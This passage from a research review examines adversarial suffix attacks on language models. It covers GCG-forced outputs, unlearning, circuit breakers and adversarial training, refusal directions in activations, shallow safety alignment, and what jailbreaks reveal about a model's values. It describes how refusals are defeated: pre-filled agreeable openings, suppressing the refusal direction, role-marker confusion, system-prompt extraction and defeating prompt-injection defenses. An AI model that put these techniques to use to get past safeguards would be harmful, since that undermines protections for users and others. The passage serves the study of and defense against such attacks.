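The same kind of search can therefore make one model either refuse or comply. A suffix that draws a refusal by mentioning a bomb relies on the model's safety training, while one that draws out bomb-making instructions has to overcome it. Llama-2 was also prone to refuse harmless requests under the system prompt used in the experiments, so forcing a refusal may have been easy.

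Researchers could test whether refusals or answers are easier to force by taking requests that the model answers about half the time, then measuring how many optimized tokens it takes to bring the refusal rate close to 100% and how many to bring it close to zero. Geiping and colleagues list the refusal suffixes and sample replies without success rates, so their results don't show which is easier.

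### Forcing unlearned text

Fine-tuning a model to forget a topic is a cleaner test than safety training, because the same sentences can be targets before and after. In the Harry Potter test by Cherepanova and Zou, such fine-tuning cut the success rate from 66% to 36%, or from about 40 of the 60 statements to about 22. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but with so few sentences the true drop could be from about 13 to 47 percentage points.

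Training can therefore make particular outputs considerably harder to force. However, more than a third of the statements still appeared word for word, and a stronger search or a longer prompt would probably have produced more.

It's less certain that the effect was specific to Harry Potter. The comparison included no sentences on other subjects, so the altered model may have become harder to steer in general. The model also assigned the statements a lower probability after unlearning, which would be expected to make any text harder to force. On this reading, unlearning worked by lowering the text's starting probability, so the search had to raise it by more. Safety training might make harmful text harder to force in the same way.

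A forced statement also isn't proof that the model still remembers the books. Several of the 60 statements are wrong. One describes Hermione's cat as white and named Snowy, but in the books it is ginger and named Crookshanks. A search can force a false sentence about the books as readily as one about the US president, and in either case the suffix may supply much of the content.

Pruning some of a model's weights can have a much larger effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found that the average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's replies under a universal suffix fell from 0.28 to 0.002 after pruning.

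### Training against optimized inputs

Standard safety training uses ordinary requests, so it may have little effect on gibberish. Some developers have trained models specifically to withstand optimized inputs.

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the model and teaches it to refuse anyway. R2D2, a version of Mistral-7B, was trained this way against GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach. The training shows the model harmful replies and pushes its internal state away from the one it would normally have while producing such text, but keeps its internal state on ordinary text the same. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model should then become incoherent when it starts to write something harmful.

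The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests under four kinds of attack. AutoDAN searches for readable prompts but optimizes for the same target strings as GCG. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request and relies much less on a target string. In the last row, the attacker writes the agreeable opening directly into the model's reply.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers |
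|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Opening written into the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |

On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut GCG's success from 44.5% to 2.5%. They also did little damage to the models' other abilities. R2D2 scored only 6.0 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.6 for the standard Mistral model and 7.5 for the one with circuit breakers. (R2D2's earlier fine-tuning also differed from the standard model's, so the attacks on it may not be the only cause.)

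*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) addresses prompt injection, where the problem is an instruction's source, not its content. It trains models to follow their user and ignore instructions that arrive inside data, such as a web page. On a common test, the training cut the success rate of injections written without a search from 100% to 0% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and from 87.0% to 3.4% against Meta's Llama-4-Scout. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge dropped by less than one point.

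### Which outputs the training protects

Safety training could make a model more resistant to GCG either by making it less steerable overall or by making a few particular outputs harder to reach. Most of the evidence suggests the second.

Zou, Phan and colleagues write that circuit breakers target content a model should never produce, and offer no defense against an attacker who only wants to change a harmless label, because no label is harmful in itself. By the same reasoning, circuit breakers shouldn't stop a suffix from forcing a 15-digit number. Protection also varied among harmful outputs. When the researchers trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in its own category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected less against the others than training on a broad one.

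R2D2's protection depended more on the attack's target string than on the harmfulness of the output. Beyer and colleagues note that the model resists attacks fairly well when they aim for the same kind of strings as the GCG attacks used in its training, but that PAIR still succeeds. The figures in the table fit this account. The success rate of AutoDAN, which shares GCG's targets, fell by more than three quarters, while PAIR's fell by about a seventh.

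Beyer and colleagues found a further sign of this with a harmless request. They asked various models for a blog post on how to use a programming library and measured the loss on a reply that began "Sure, here's a blog post". The loss was extremely high on models with circuit breakers and on two kinds of adversarially trained model, known as CAT and LAT. They suspect that the training data contained many harmful replies with similar openings. If so, part of the protection comes from making "Sure, here's" improbable, and GCG looks weaker than it is because it usually targets that phrase. The test used a single request and no suffix, so it shows the loss at the start of a search but not how far the search could reduce it.

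In a side test in *SecAlign*, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, no plain-language attack made the trained model output the planted word, whether it was "Hacked", "Serendipity" or "Hello World". Training a model to treat instructions according to their source seems to protect against harmless outputs as well as malicious ones. The protection applies only to text in the data, so a user who asks for the word directly should still get it.

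*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) reports one of the few tests of whether training can make ordinary text harder to force. The researchers trained very small models, with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, on simple children's stories. They trained most of the models to reconstruct their input from the gradients of the loss, as well as to predict the next token. They hoped this would tie each continuation more closely to a sensible prompt. They then used GCG to search for gibberish that would lead to the same continuation as a real story opening.

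GCG's success rate was 95.9% on the model with standard training, between 82.8% and 89.3% on five of the six variants, and 0.8% on the sixth. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the sixth variant, including its training, and got the same result, which they say needs deeper investigation. That variant's training acts directly on the gradients, which GCG uses to make its shortlists, so it may have made them useless as a guide without removing the prompts that GCG was looking for. A search that doesn't use gradients could test this.

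The five modest results suggest that training can make harmless text slightly harder to force, at least in tiny models with no safety training. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on a larger model. Researchers could try to force random digits, headlines and encyclopedia sentences on R2D2, Meta-SecAlign or a model with circuit breakers, and compare the success rates with those on the same model before its safety training. They would need little more than existing code and openly available models.

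### Newer searches

Success rates measured after robustness training depend on how strong the attacks are. Within weeks of the circuit-breaker paper, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of its tests, in which the attacker can feed the model any input vectors, not only those of real tokens. They reached a 100% success rate on both Mistral and Llama-3, where Zou, Phan and colleagues had reported 15.7% and 9.6%.

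Nobody can type such inputs into a chatbot, and Schwinn and Geisler call the threat unrealistically strong for proprietary models. They recommend the test as a check on other tests, because an attacker who can choose any input vectors should nearly always succeed, so a low success rate suggests that the attack was weak. Their attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. This fits Jiang and Haghtalab's proofs, which don't depend on what a model has learned but cover only single steps, not whole replies.

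Attacks that use real text have also become more effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defense succeeded on every harmful request in a standard test of circuit breakers. It also found that Meta-SecAlign offered essentially no protection against such attacks, although a fixed set of injections succeeded against it only 2% of the time. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that newer automated searches forced the chosen output in 100% of tests on the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier searches.

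These results don't rule out a lasting gain from safety training. A success rate of 100% shows that a search had enough computing power to succeed, but not how much more it needed because of the training. If forcing an output took a hundred times as long after the training, that would matter to a developer, even if every search eventually succeeded. To measure the difference, researchers would have to run the same search on a model before and after the training and record the success rate at several compute budgets. Beyer and colleagues similarly ask for comparisons at matched budgets, because a single success rate depends on both the strength of a method and the effort put into it.

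## Whether defeating a refusal uses a mechanism of its own

Defeating a refusal may require less of a suffix than forcing a 15-digit number. To force the number, a suffix has to supply the digits, whereas the model can already write the answer it refuses to give. If refusing depends on one small part of the model, a suffix could work by disabling that part, which would be a different mechanism from the one that forces numbers. Suffixes may instead defeat refusals the same way they force numbers and web addresses.

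### A direction that controls refusal

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space often corresponds to a property of the text, such as its language or topic. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing.

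Arditi et al. (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each formatting token between the request and the reply. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a candidate refusal direction for each layer and token, and they kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of requests.

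To test it, they removed the direction from every activation while the model ran:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x is the activation and r̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The formula removes the part of x that points along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse far more of 100 harmless requests. For example, when asked about the benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

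Removing the direction barely changed the models' scores on three of four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The scores fell on the fourth, which covers misinformation and conspiracy theories, topics that models sometimes refuse to discuss.

This is the best evidence that refusals are special. Deleting one direction could hardly make a model print a chosen 15-digit number, because the deletion doesn't specify the digits. But the direction doesn't account for every refusal. Removing it made Llama-2-7B give harmful answers to only 22.6% of a standard set of requests when the model had its default system prompt, compared with 79.9% without the prompt.

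To see how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues also ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen-1.8B-Chat alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The direction was strongly active with the request alone and with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of a harmless request. The suffix also affected attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew on the suffix instead. The test covered only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

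*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested GCG suffixes optimized on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, which succeeded 53.7% of the time. Holding two refusal-related features of the model's activations at a fixed level made the suffixes succeed much less often, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most about seven points. This is what one would expect if the suffixes worked by suppressing those features, but pushing a model towards refusal would also block attacks that work in some other way.

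### More than one direction

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extended the method to other reasons for declining a request. Their 11 groups of requests included harmful requests, requests no text model could carry out, and requests missing necessary details. Each group yielded its own direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

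Adding any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the three tested models refused. Refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety.

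A common mechanism seems to control refusals, but it isn't tied to harm. It can also make a model refuse a question that is merely incomplete.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two other revisions. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, at the tokens of the request, and for refusal, at the tokens after it. Some attacks that suppress the refusal leave the harmfulness signal in place, so a suffix may stop a model from refusing without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful.

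The refusal signal is also present in more than one place. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) ran searches on Llama-2-7B to weaken the refusal direction rather than to produce a target string. Weakening it across all layers and tokens worked better than at a single point.

### A quiet refusal direction without an attack

An ordinary instruction can also suppress the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took questions from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question twice, once as an open question and once with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter.

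Llama-3.1-8B usually refused some of the open questions. It almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of these questions, and it answered them about as accurately as the questions it never refused in either form. For these usually refused questions, the activations had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice version, compared with about 0.03 for harmless text.

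The researchers also followed the model's predictions from layer to layer. With an open question, a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. With a multiple-choice question, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and no refusal formed. When they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads made little difference. The results for Qwen3-8B were in the same direction but much weaker.

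The instruction only fixed the form of the output. The prompt contained no optimized suffix and did not disguise its subject. Low activation along the refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that a suffix targeted refusal in particular, because activation may drop whenever something else strongly determines the next token. Switching off the heads had only a small effect, which suggests that competition over the next token explains only part of the drop.

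### Safety training mostly changes the opening

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training takes a shortcut by mainly changing the first few words of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining on ordinary text already makes a base model unlikely to follow such an opening with instructions, so changing only the first few words can make it look safe.

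To see whether real safety training does this, they compared each chat model with its base version on harmful answers that another model had written. The two models' token probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They also started the chat models' replies with the beginning of a harmful answer. As they made this beginning longer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

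Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies don't start explaining a crime and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so training has almost no chance to correct what would follow.

Shallow training makes refusals unusual in one respect, because the first few tokens determine the rest of the reply. But it also means that an attacker needs no special method to defeat them, since ordinary string forcing is enough when the forced string is a short, agreeable opening.

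Training can reduce this shallowness. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made attacks less successful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method, tested on three models, that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between 20 and 100 tokens into a reply.

### Suffixes that work on other requests

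A suffix can defeat a refusal without producing the string it was optimized to produce, whereas a suffix meant to force a string fails if that string doesn't appear. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) optimized 50 suffixes, each to make the model answer one harmful request with an agreeable opening that named the request. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests.

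On Llama-2, the suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Even a suffix picked at random had a higher success rate across all the requests than the suffixes had on the requests they were made for.

Suppose a search optimizes a suffix to make a model begin "Sure, here is how to write malware". If the same suffix also makes the model explain how to pick a lock, its effect is more general than producing that sentence. Huang, Shah and colleagues infer that some suffixes switch off a safety mechanism. A workshop version of their study, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, directly contrasts switching off such a mechanism with making a model repeat a target string.

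The evidence does not fully support this inference. All 50 targets were openings that agreed to the request, so a suffix could still be forcing a string, just the shorter one they shared, "Sure, here is", and leaving the model to fill in the new request from its context. Choosing the best of 50 suffixes also favours lucky ones. The researchers repeated some searches ten times to check for luck and found that certain requests yielded better suffixes than others.

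Adding a measure of the refusal direction to the suffix search raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to 58%. Suppressing the direction is therefore an effective way to defeat a refusal. This doesn't show that ordinary GCG suffixes work that way, especially since nearly all of them had failed on this model.

### What a suffix does at the end of the prompt

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized for one harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests. They traced the suffixes' effect to the formatting tokens just before the reply. When they stopped those tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly every successful attack failed, even if they made the reply begin with "Sure". When they copied the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one,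 most of the failed attacks succeeded.

They also measured how much the suffix contributed to the attention output at the last token. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the output, and the request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a correlation that peaked at 0.55 in one layer.

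One result suggests that these suffixes do more than force an agreeable opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening into the reply themselves, the model still gave more harmful answers with a GCG suffix than with a row of exclamation marks. Blocking the path to the formatting tokens also defeated more than 60% of these attacks for most of the suffixes.

The experiments don't settle whether the dominance is specific to refusals. The comparison texts included an insistent demand that the reply start with a greeting, which is a harmless goal, but a person wrote it, not an optimizer. The researchers also found that GCG suffixes dominated unusually strongly after harmless requests, but they didn't test suffixes optimized for a harmless output. A model computes the first token of its reply at the last formatting token, so any suffix that dictates a reply has to act there. Suffixes that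 force a number or an empty reply might therefore dominate just as much, which the same measurements could test.

Dominating attention isn't the only way to defeat a refusal, either. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimized tokens to go before the request instead of after it. On Llama-2-7B, these defeated 35% of refusals, compared with 40% for suffixes. In the successful attacks with tokens in front, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the added tokens. (They measured attention from the tokens of the reply, while Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the formatting tokens.)

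### The same tricks for unrelated goals

Geiping and colleagues compared the suffixes they had found for all their goals and saw the same techniques repeatedly. If defeating a refusal required its own method, suffixes for that purpose should look different from the others.

| Device | What it looks like | Some goals it served |
|---|---|---|
| Code-like text | Commands that define or rewrite text | An obscenity, the system prompt, a refund |
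| Confusion about who is speaking | Imitation role markers, or brackets left open | An obscenity, the system prompt, a refund |
| Switching languages | Keywords in German, Russian or Chinese | An obscenity, the system prompt |
| Glitch tokens | Rare scraps of web pages | An obscenity, the length of replies |
| Calls to action | Orders to write or respond | A refund, refusals of harmless requests |
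| Appeals to authority | Invented people who give instructions | A refund |

Code-like text was the most common pattern in the optimized suffixes. Geiping and colleagues suggest that a model treats code as a domain with its own rules, where printing an obscenity can be correct program output even though an assistant shouldn't swear at a user.

Some suffixes exploit the format of a conversation by opening a bracket without closing it. The model begins its reply by continuing the text inside the bracket, as though the user's message had not ended. Often it then closes the bracket and responds normally.

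A glitch token arises when a string is very common in the text used to build the vocabulary, and so gets its own token, but is rare in the training text. The model then learns little about how to handle it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which caused bizarre behaviour in GPT-3. GCG kept selecting such tokens in Llama-2, among them "oreferrer" and "Mediabestanden", though Geiping and colleagues weren't looking for them. A more careful choice of vocabulary would remove them.

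The overlap supports the view that overcoming a refusal works like forcing any other output. One suffix that made Llama-2 agree to a harmful request consisted only of punctuation and symbols, like some of the suffixes that make a model reveal its system prompt or end its reply. But most of the suffixes came from one search method on one model, so they would share some features whatever the goal. Suffixes that look alike can also have different effects inside the model. And none of the devices is essential, since suffixes without code-like tokens could still extract system prompts, though less effectively.

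### Refusals in Shakespearean English

The mock-Shakespearean refusals came from a search that penalized a list of stock refusal phrases. In one, Llama-2 responded to a user who wanted to spy through a neighbour's webcam with a warning that this would make him a "scurvy knave".

The suffix had changed the style of the refusal but not the decision to refuse. Evidently, switching off refusal isn't always the easiest way to make stock refusals improbable, since the search found a change of style instead. The case shows that refusing doesn't depend on a few fixed phrases, even though Llama-2 nearly always uses them. This agrees with the finding of Joad and colleagues that refusals share a common core and differ in style.

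Penalizing refusals may still work in some cases. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) included refusal suppression in their objective and achieved higher success rates than earlier attacks. Huang, Shah and colleagues penalized the refusal direction instead of a list of phrases, which makes it harder for the model to refuse using words that aren't on the list.

### Objections after a forced phrase

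Models sometimes objected to what they had just written. After a suffix made Amber-Safe produce an obscenity, the model continued, "No, I don't get it. Why are you saying that?" Llama-2 asked the user to answer without using prohibited words. Geiping and colleagues think the model sometimes mistook the obscenity for the user's words, though at other times it seemed to be commenting on its own output.

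In these cases, the suffix controlled a few tokens, and then the model returned to its usual behavior. This also happens with harmful requests. In some of the failed attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues collected, the model began by offering to help and then refused.

A successful attack on a refusal has to last longer, because the harmful answer comes after the opening. Shallow safety training helps explain how it can last, since little in that training teaches the model to stop once it has started a harmful reply. The model's activations may still contain the information needed to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in the activations become clearer as a harmful reply goes on. These signs appear mainly when the researchers insert the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and are much fainter in the reply's own tokens.

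### How far the suffixes generalize

If refusals have a general "off switch", a suffix optimized on only one request should work on requests in general. The table compares this transfer with that of suffixes that force other behaviours.

| Forced behaviour | Inputs used in the search | Success on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | One request | 2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 11% on Gemma-2-2B, 35% on Qwen2.5-1.5B |
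| Giving one fixed reply | One request | 0.6% |
| Answering a harmful request | 25 requests | 84% on Llama-2-7B |
| Giving one fixed reply | 50 varied requests | 92.6% |
| Reciting the system prompt | A collection of system prompts | 90.4% average overlap on Llama-2-7B |

The first row gives Ben-Tov and colleagues' average results for standard GCG suffixes. With a single input, suffixes that defeat refusals generalize better than those that force a fixed reply, but the difference disappears with many inputs.

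The first difference may arise because giving one fixed reply to everything requires a model to ignore each new request, while answering a harmful request only requires it to treat that request like any other. The scoring is also stricter for a fixed reply.

How well suffixes transfer between models depends heavily on the model under attack. Eddoubi and colleagues optimized suffixes for 100 harmful requests on each of five open models, then tried them on the other four. They counted a success if the tokens worked either before or after the request. Suffixes optimized on other models succeeded on none of the requests with Llama-2-7B and at most 5% with Qwen2.5-7B, but on 39% to 59% with Mistral-7B and 52% to 73% with Vicuna-7B. Mistral and Vicuna were also the easiest to attack with suffixes optimized on them directly. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore reflect weak refusals in the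 target model.

Some evidence also suggests a shared mechanism. In the tests by Huang, Shah and colleagues, the best ordinary GCG suffix from Llama-3 worked on 2% of new requests to GPT-4o and none of those to GPT-4. When the search also penalized Llama-3's refusal direction, the rates rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 30% for GPT-4. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, likewise found that attacks transfer better without unnecessary constraints on the search.

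The queries that extracted system prompts on Poe also transferred, as did some of the suffixes that lengthened a model's reasoning. In both cases, the suffix triggers something that many models already do, such as copying text or continuing to reason. Many models also already answer requests, but they don't already print a particular random number. There appear to be no published tests of whether suffixes that force exact strings transfer.

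### Why refusals are cheap to flip

The token-forcing loss gives a rough idea of how hard it is to defeat a refusal. Suppose safety training has reduced the probability of "Sure" after a harmful request to one in a million. Its surprisal is then 13.8 nats, and even at one in a billion it would be only 20.7 nats. The rest of the compliant opening adds less, because it mostly repeats words from the request. By the earlier estimates, an ordinary ten-token sentence has a surprisal of about 32 nats, and ten random tokens have 116.

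Defeating a refusal is therefore easier than forcing a model to output a specific text, but it is not unusually easy compared with changing other behaviours that depend on the first token or two. Ending a reply immediately, for example, requires just one token.

The short opening explains much of the weakness of refusals, but not all of it. Forcing the Qwen2.5 models to begin agreeably did not always produce a harmful answer, since some of their answers were agreeable but harmless. The suffixes for Gemma-2-2B still helped the attack after the researchers had supplied the opening. Deeper training also makes refusals harder to defeat. With circuit breakers, Mistral-7B rarely gave a harmful answer even when its reply already began agreeably.

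The ability to consider a request at length before answering did not protect OpenAI's o3-mini from an optimized suffix in early 2025. Huang, Shah and colleagues reached a 66% success rate against it with a single suffix from Llama-3, using a version of their attack that starts from a hand-written prompt instead of gibberish. They had no access to o3-mini's weights, and their search did not use its reasoning.

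## From general control to conclusions about a model's values

It is easy to read a flipped refusal as a sign that a model's safety values are weak or absent. The case against that reading has three premises:

1. Optimized suffixes can force a wide range of outputs, most of them unrelated to safety.
2. Flipping a refusal takes the same method, at a comparable cost.
3. A method that works whether or not a model has a value gives no evidence about that value.

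If all three are true, flipped refusals reveal little about whether safety training gave a model values that guide it in other situations.

We can describe a model's "values" without implying that it has a mind. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, frames alignment purely in terms of behaviour, to avoid taking a stance on what it would mean for an AI system to have moral values. A deep value can likewise be defined as a tendency to avoid helping with harm, provided the tendency holds in many situations, including new ones, and affects the whole reply. A shallow value is a habit of opening with a refusal when a request resembles those used in training.

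### The range of forced outputs

Suffixes can't force everything, as GCG's failures on random tokens and long sentences show.

But for the argument to hold, suffixes only have to force outputs about as hard to reach as an agreeable opening. Such openings are short, and GCG usually succeeded on targets of up to ten tokens. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that for almost any trained network and any chosen behaviour, someone can construct an input that causes the behaviour. Much of the early research was on image classifiers, which give the wrong label after tiny changes to a picture, and nobody takes those errors as evidence of what a classifier values.

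The gap is wider for commercial models, because most experiments on forced strings used small open models. Researchers have used suffixes to flip refusals on o3-mini and to lengthen its reasoning, but apparently no one has published an attempt to force arbitrary strings from it. Attributing a flipped refusal on such a model to its general steerability therefore requires extrapolating from other models.

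### The cost of flipping a refusal

The premise that flipping a refusal is about as hard as forcing other outputs has less support. Refusals depend heavily on one direction in a model's activations, and a suffix optimized on a single harmful request sometimes works on many others. Both facts suggest a suffix might turn off a mechanism that exists only for refusing.

The main reply is that an agreeable opening is a short and not very unlikely target, and that suffixes that flip refusals use many of the same devices as those that force other outputs. This reply relies on rough estimates and comparisons between experiments that differed in many ways. Until someone runs matched searches for harmful and harmless outputs, it is a reasonable guess that both take comparable effort to force.

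### What a flip does to the odds

The third premise is strictly true only if the method works exactly as often with the value as without it. In practice, a deep value might make a flip slightly less likely. Bayes' rule shows how much a small difference matters:

odds after the flip = odds before × P(flip | shallow) / P(flip | deep)

These are the odds that the model's values are shallow rather than deep, and the fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

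In an invented example, an observer considers shallow and deep values equally likely before seeing any attack. A good search flips a refusal with probability 0.99 if the values are shallow and 0.95 if they are deep. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so a flip raises the probability of shallow values from 50% to 51%.

A failed search would be more informative. The search has a 0.01 probability of failing if the model's values are shallow and 0.05 if they are deep. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.2, and a failure lowers the probability of shallow values to 17%. But an observer who suspects that the search was weak should expect failure in both cases, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

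Flips on one model are far from independent, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied together. If a universal suffix works on one request, it will probably work on the next, whatever the model's values are. If 100 flips were independent, multiplying their ratios (each about 1.04 after rounding) would give a combined ratio of about 62, which would raise the probability of shallow values above 98%. To reach that figure, an observer would also need to know the two probabilities to within a few percentage points, and Beyer and colleagues found that the choice of set-up alone can change GCG's success rate by more than that.

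An attack that succeeds less often can give stronger evidence about whether a model had safety training. Before GCG, Carlini and colleagues used a search method called ARCA to change up to 30 tokens after a question, trying to make a model write one to three toxic tokens. It succeeded 61% of the time on a LLaMA model trained to chat but not for safety, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which they classed as aligned. If those rates were typical of models without and with safety training, a success would favour a model without safety training by a likelihood ratio of almost 8. GCG later forced exact harmful strings from Vicuna in 88 of 100 cases, so a success with GCG does little to distinguish the two kinds of model.

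Carlini and colleagues didn't conclude from the 8% rate that Vicuna was robust. They ran the existing attacks on cases where they knew a working input existed, and the attacks failed to find it. The low rate may therefore have shown only that safety training made working inputs harder to find, not that it removed them.

At the other extreme, an attacker who can feed a model any input vectors should succeed almost every time, as Schwinn and Geisler did. The likelihood ratio is then very close to 1, so a flip is almost no evidence about the model's values.

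### When the cost is evidence

The amount of computing needed to flip a refusal can be more informative than the fact that it can be flipped. Suppose researchers compare that amount with the computing needed to force a harmless output of the same length and surprisal. The probabilities in this table are again invented, and the last column starts from a probability of 50%.

| Cost of flipping the refusal | Probability if shallow | Probability if deep | Likelihood ratio | Probability of shallow values afterwards |
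|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower than for the harmless output | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% |
| About the same | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Much higher, or no flip found | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 17% |

If overriding refusals took unusually little optimization, that would therefore restore some of the evidence that the argument removes. It would suggest that refusing is a fragile addition to the model, easier to undo than an ordinary preference for one word over another.

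The middle row is awkward for the argument. Its defenders have to maintain that harmful outputs are about as hard to force as harmless ones. But a deep value might be expected to add some resistance, so equal difficulty is itself mild evidence that the value is shallow, or at least that it has no effect on strange inputs. Defenders therefore can't use equal difficulty to dismiss flipped refusals while also treating it as neutral about values.

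Evidence that a suffix acts on a special mechanism for refusing could also matter. Suppose researchers find a suffix that works by switching off a component used only for refusing, and the probability of this finding is 0.5 if the model's values are shallow and 0.2 if they are deep. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the probability of shallow values from 50% to 71%. A larger ratio would be hard to justify, because a deep value might also act through a single component. Some attacks suppress a model's refusal but leave its internal signal of harmfulness in place. The model may have a value that can no longer affect its output, or it may recognize harm but never have had any tendency to avoid it beyond the habit of refusing.

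### Three readings of the same results

Cherepanova and Zou found that toxic sentences were no harder to force than harmless ones, and they suggest that the models may not be effectively aligned for out-of-distribution prompts, meaning prompts unlike those in the training data. Their comparison supports this claim about how far safety training reaches much better than merely getting a model to comply with a request it had refused would. If the training had worked equally well on all inputs, toxic text should have been harder to force.

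Cherepanova and Zou also found that the gibberish prompts, though they look random, are more orderly than random strings of tokens and form a cluster in the model's internal representations. This makes them a recognizable kind of out-of-distribution input, one that safety training seems to have missed. The researchers also suggest that the Vicuna models were easier to control than the Llama models because extensive fine-tuning for helpfulness made them more responsive to unusual inputs. If so, a high success rate may partly measure how readily a model follows any prompt, which is separate from its attitude to harm.

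Geiping and colleagues ask, as a matter of security, whether anyone can confine a language model at all, or whether users who can type freely can coerce it into anything it is technically capable of. They conclude that developers should treat any output produced in response to user input as insecure. Engineers have the same reason to check a model's output before acting on it whether the model has deep values, shallow values or none.

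Jiang and Haghtalab come closest to making the argument about values. Because some input can produce almost any output, they recommend caution in judging a model's safety from its outputs alone, especially when someone has chosen inputs outside typical use. They make the same point about copyright, where people cite a model's ability to print a protected sentence as evidence that its developer trained it on the source. GPT-2 could print news sentences written long after its training, so this ability is weak evidence that the model was trained on the text.

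They also point out that being able to produce every output is separate from capability. A function that returns its input unchanged can produce every possible output. Such a program will print a threat if someone types one, but the threat is no evidence about the program's values because the program has none.

Jiang and Haghtalab combine this caution with pessimism about safety training as a defense. They distinguish training a model to be safe from filtering its outputs, and take their results as further evidence that training alone isn't enough. One can consistently hold that a forced output shows little about a model's values and that the model's developer still needs a filter.

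### Optimists, critics and the word "control"

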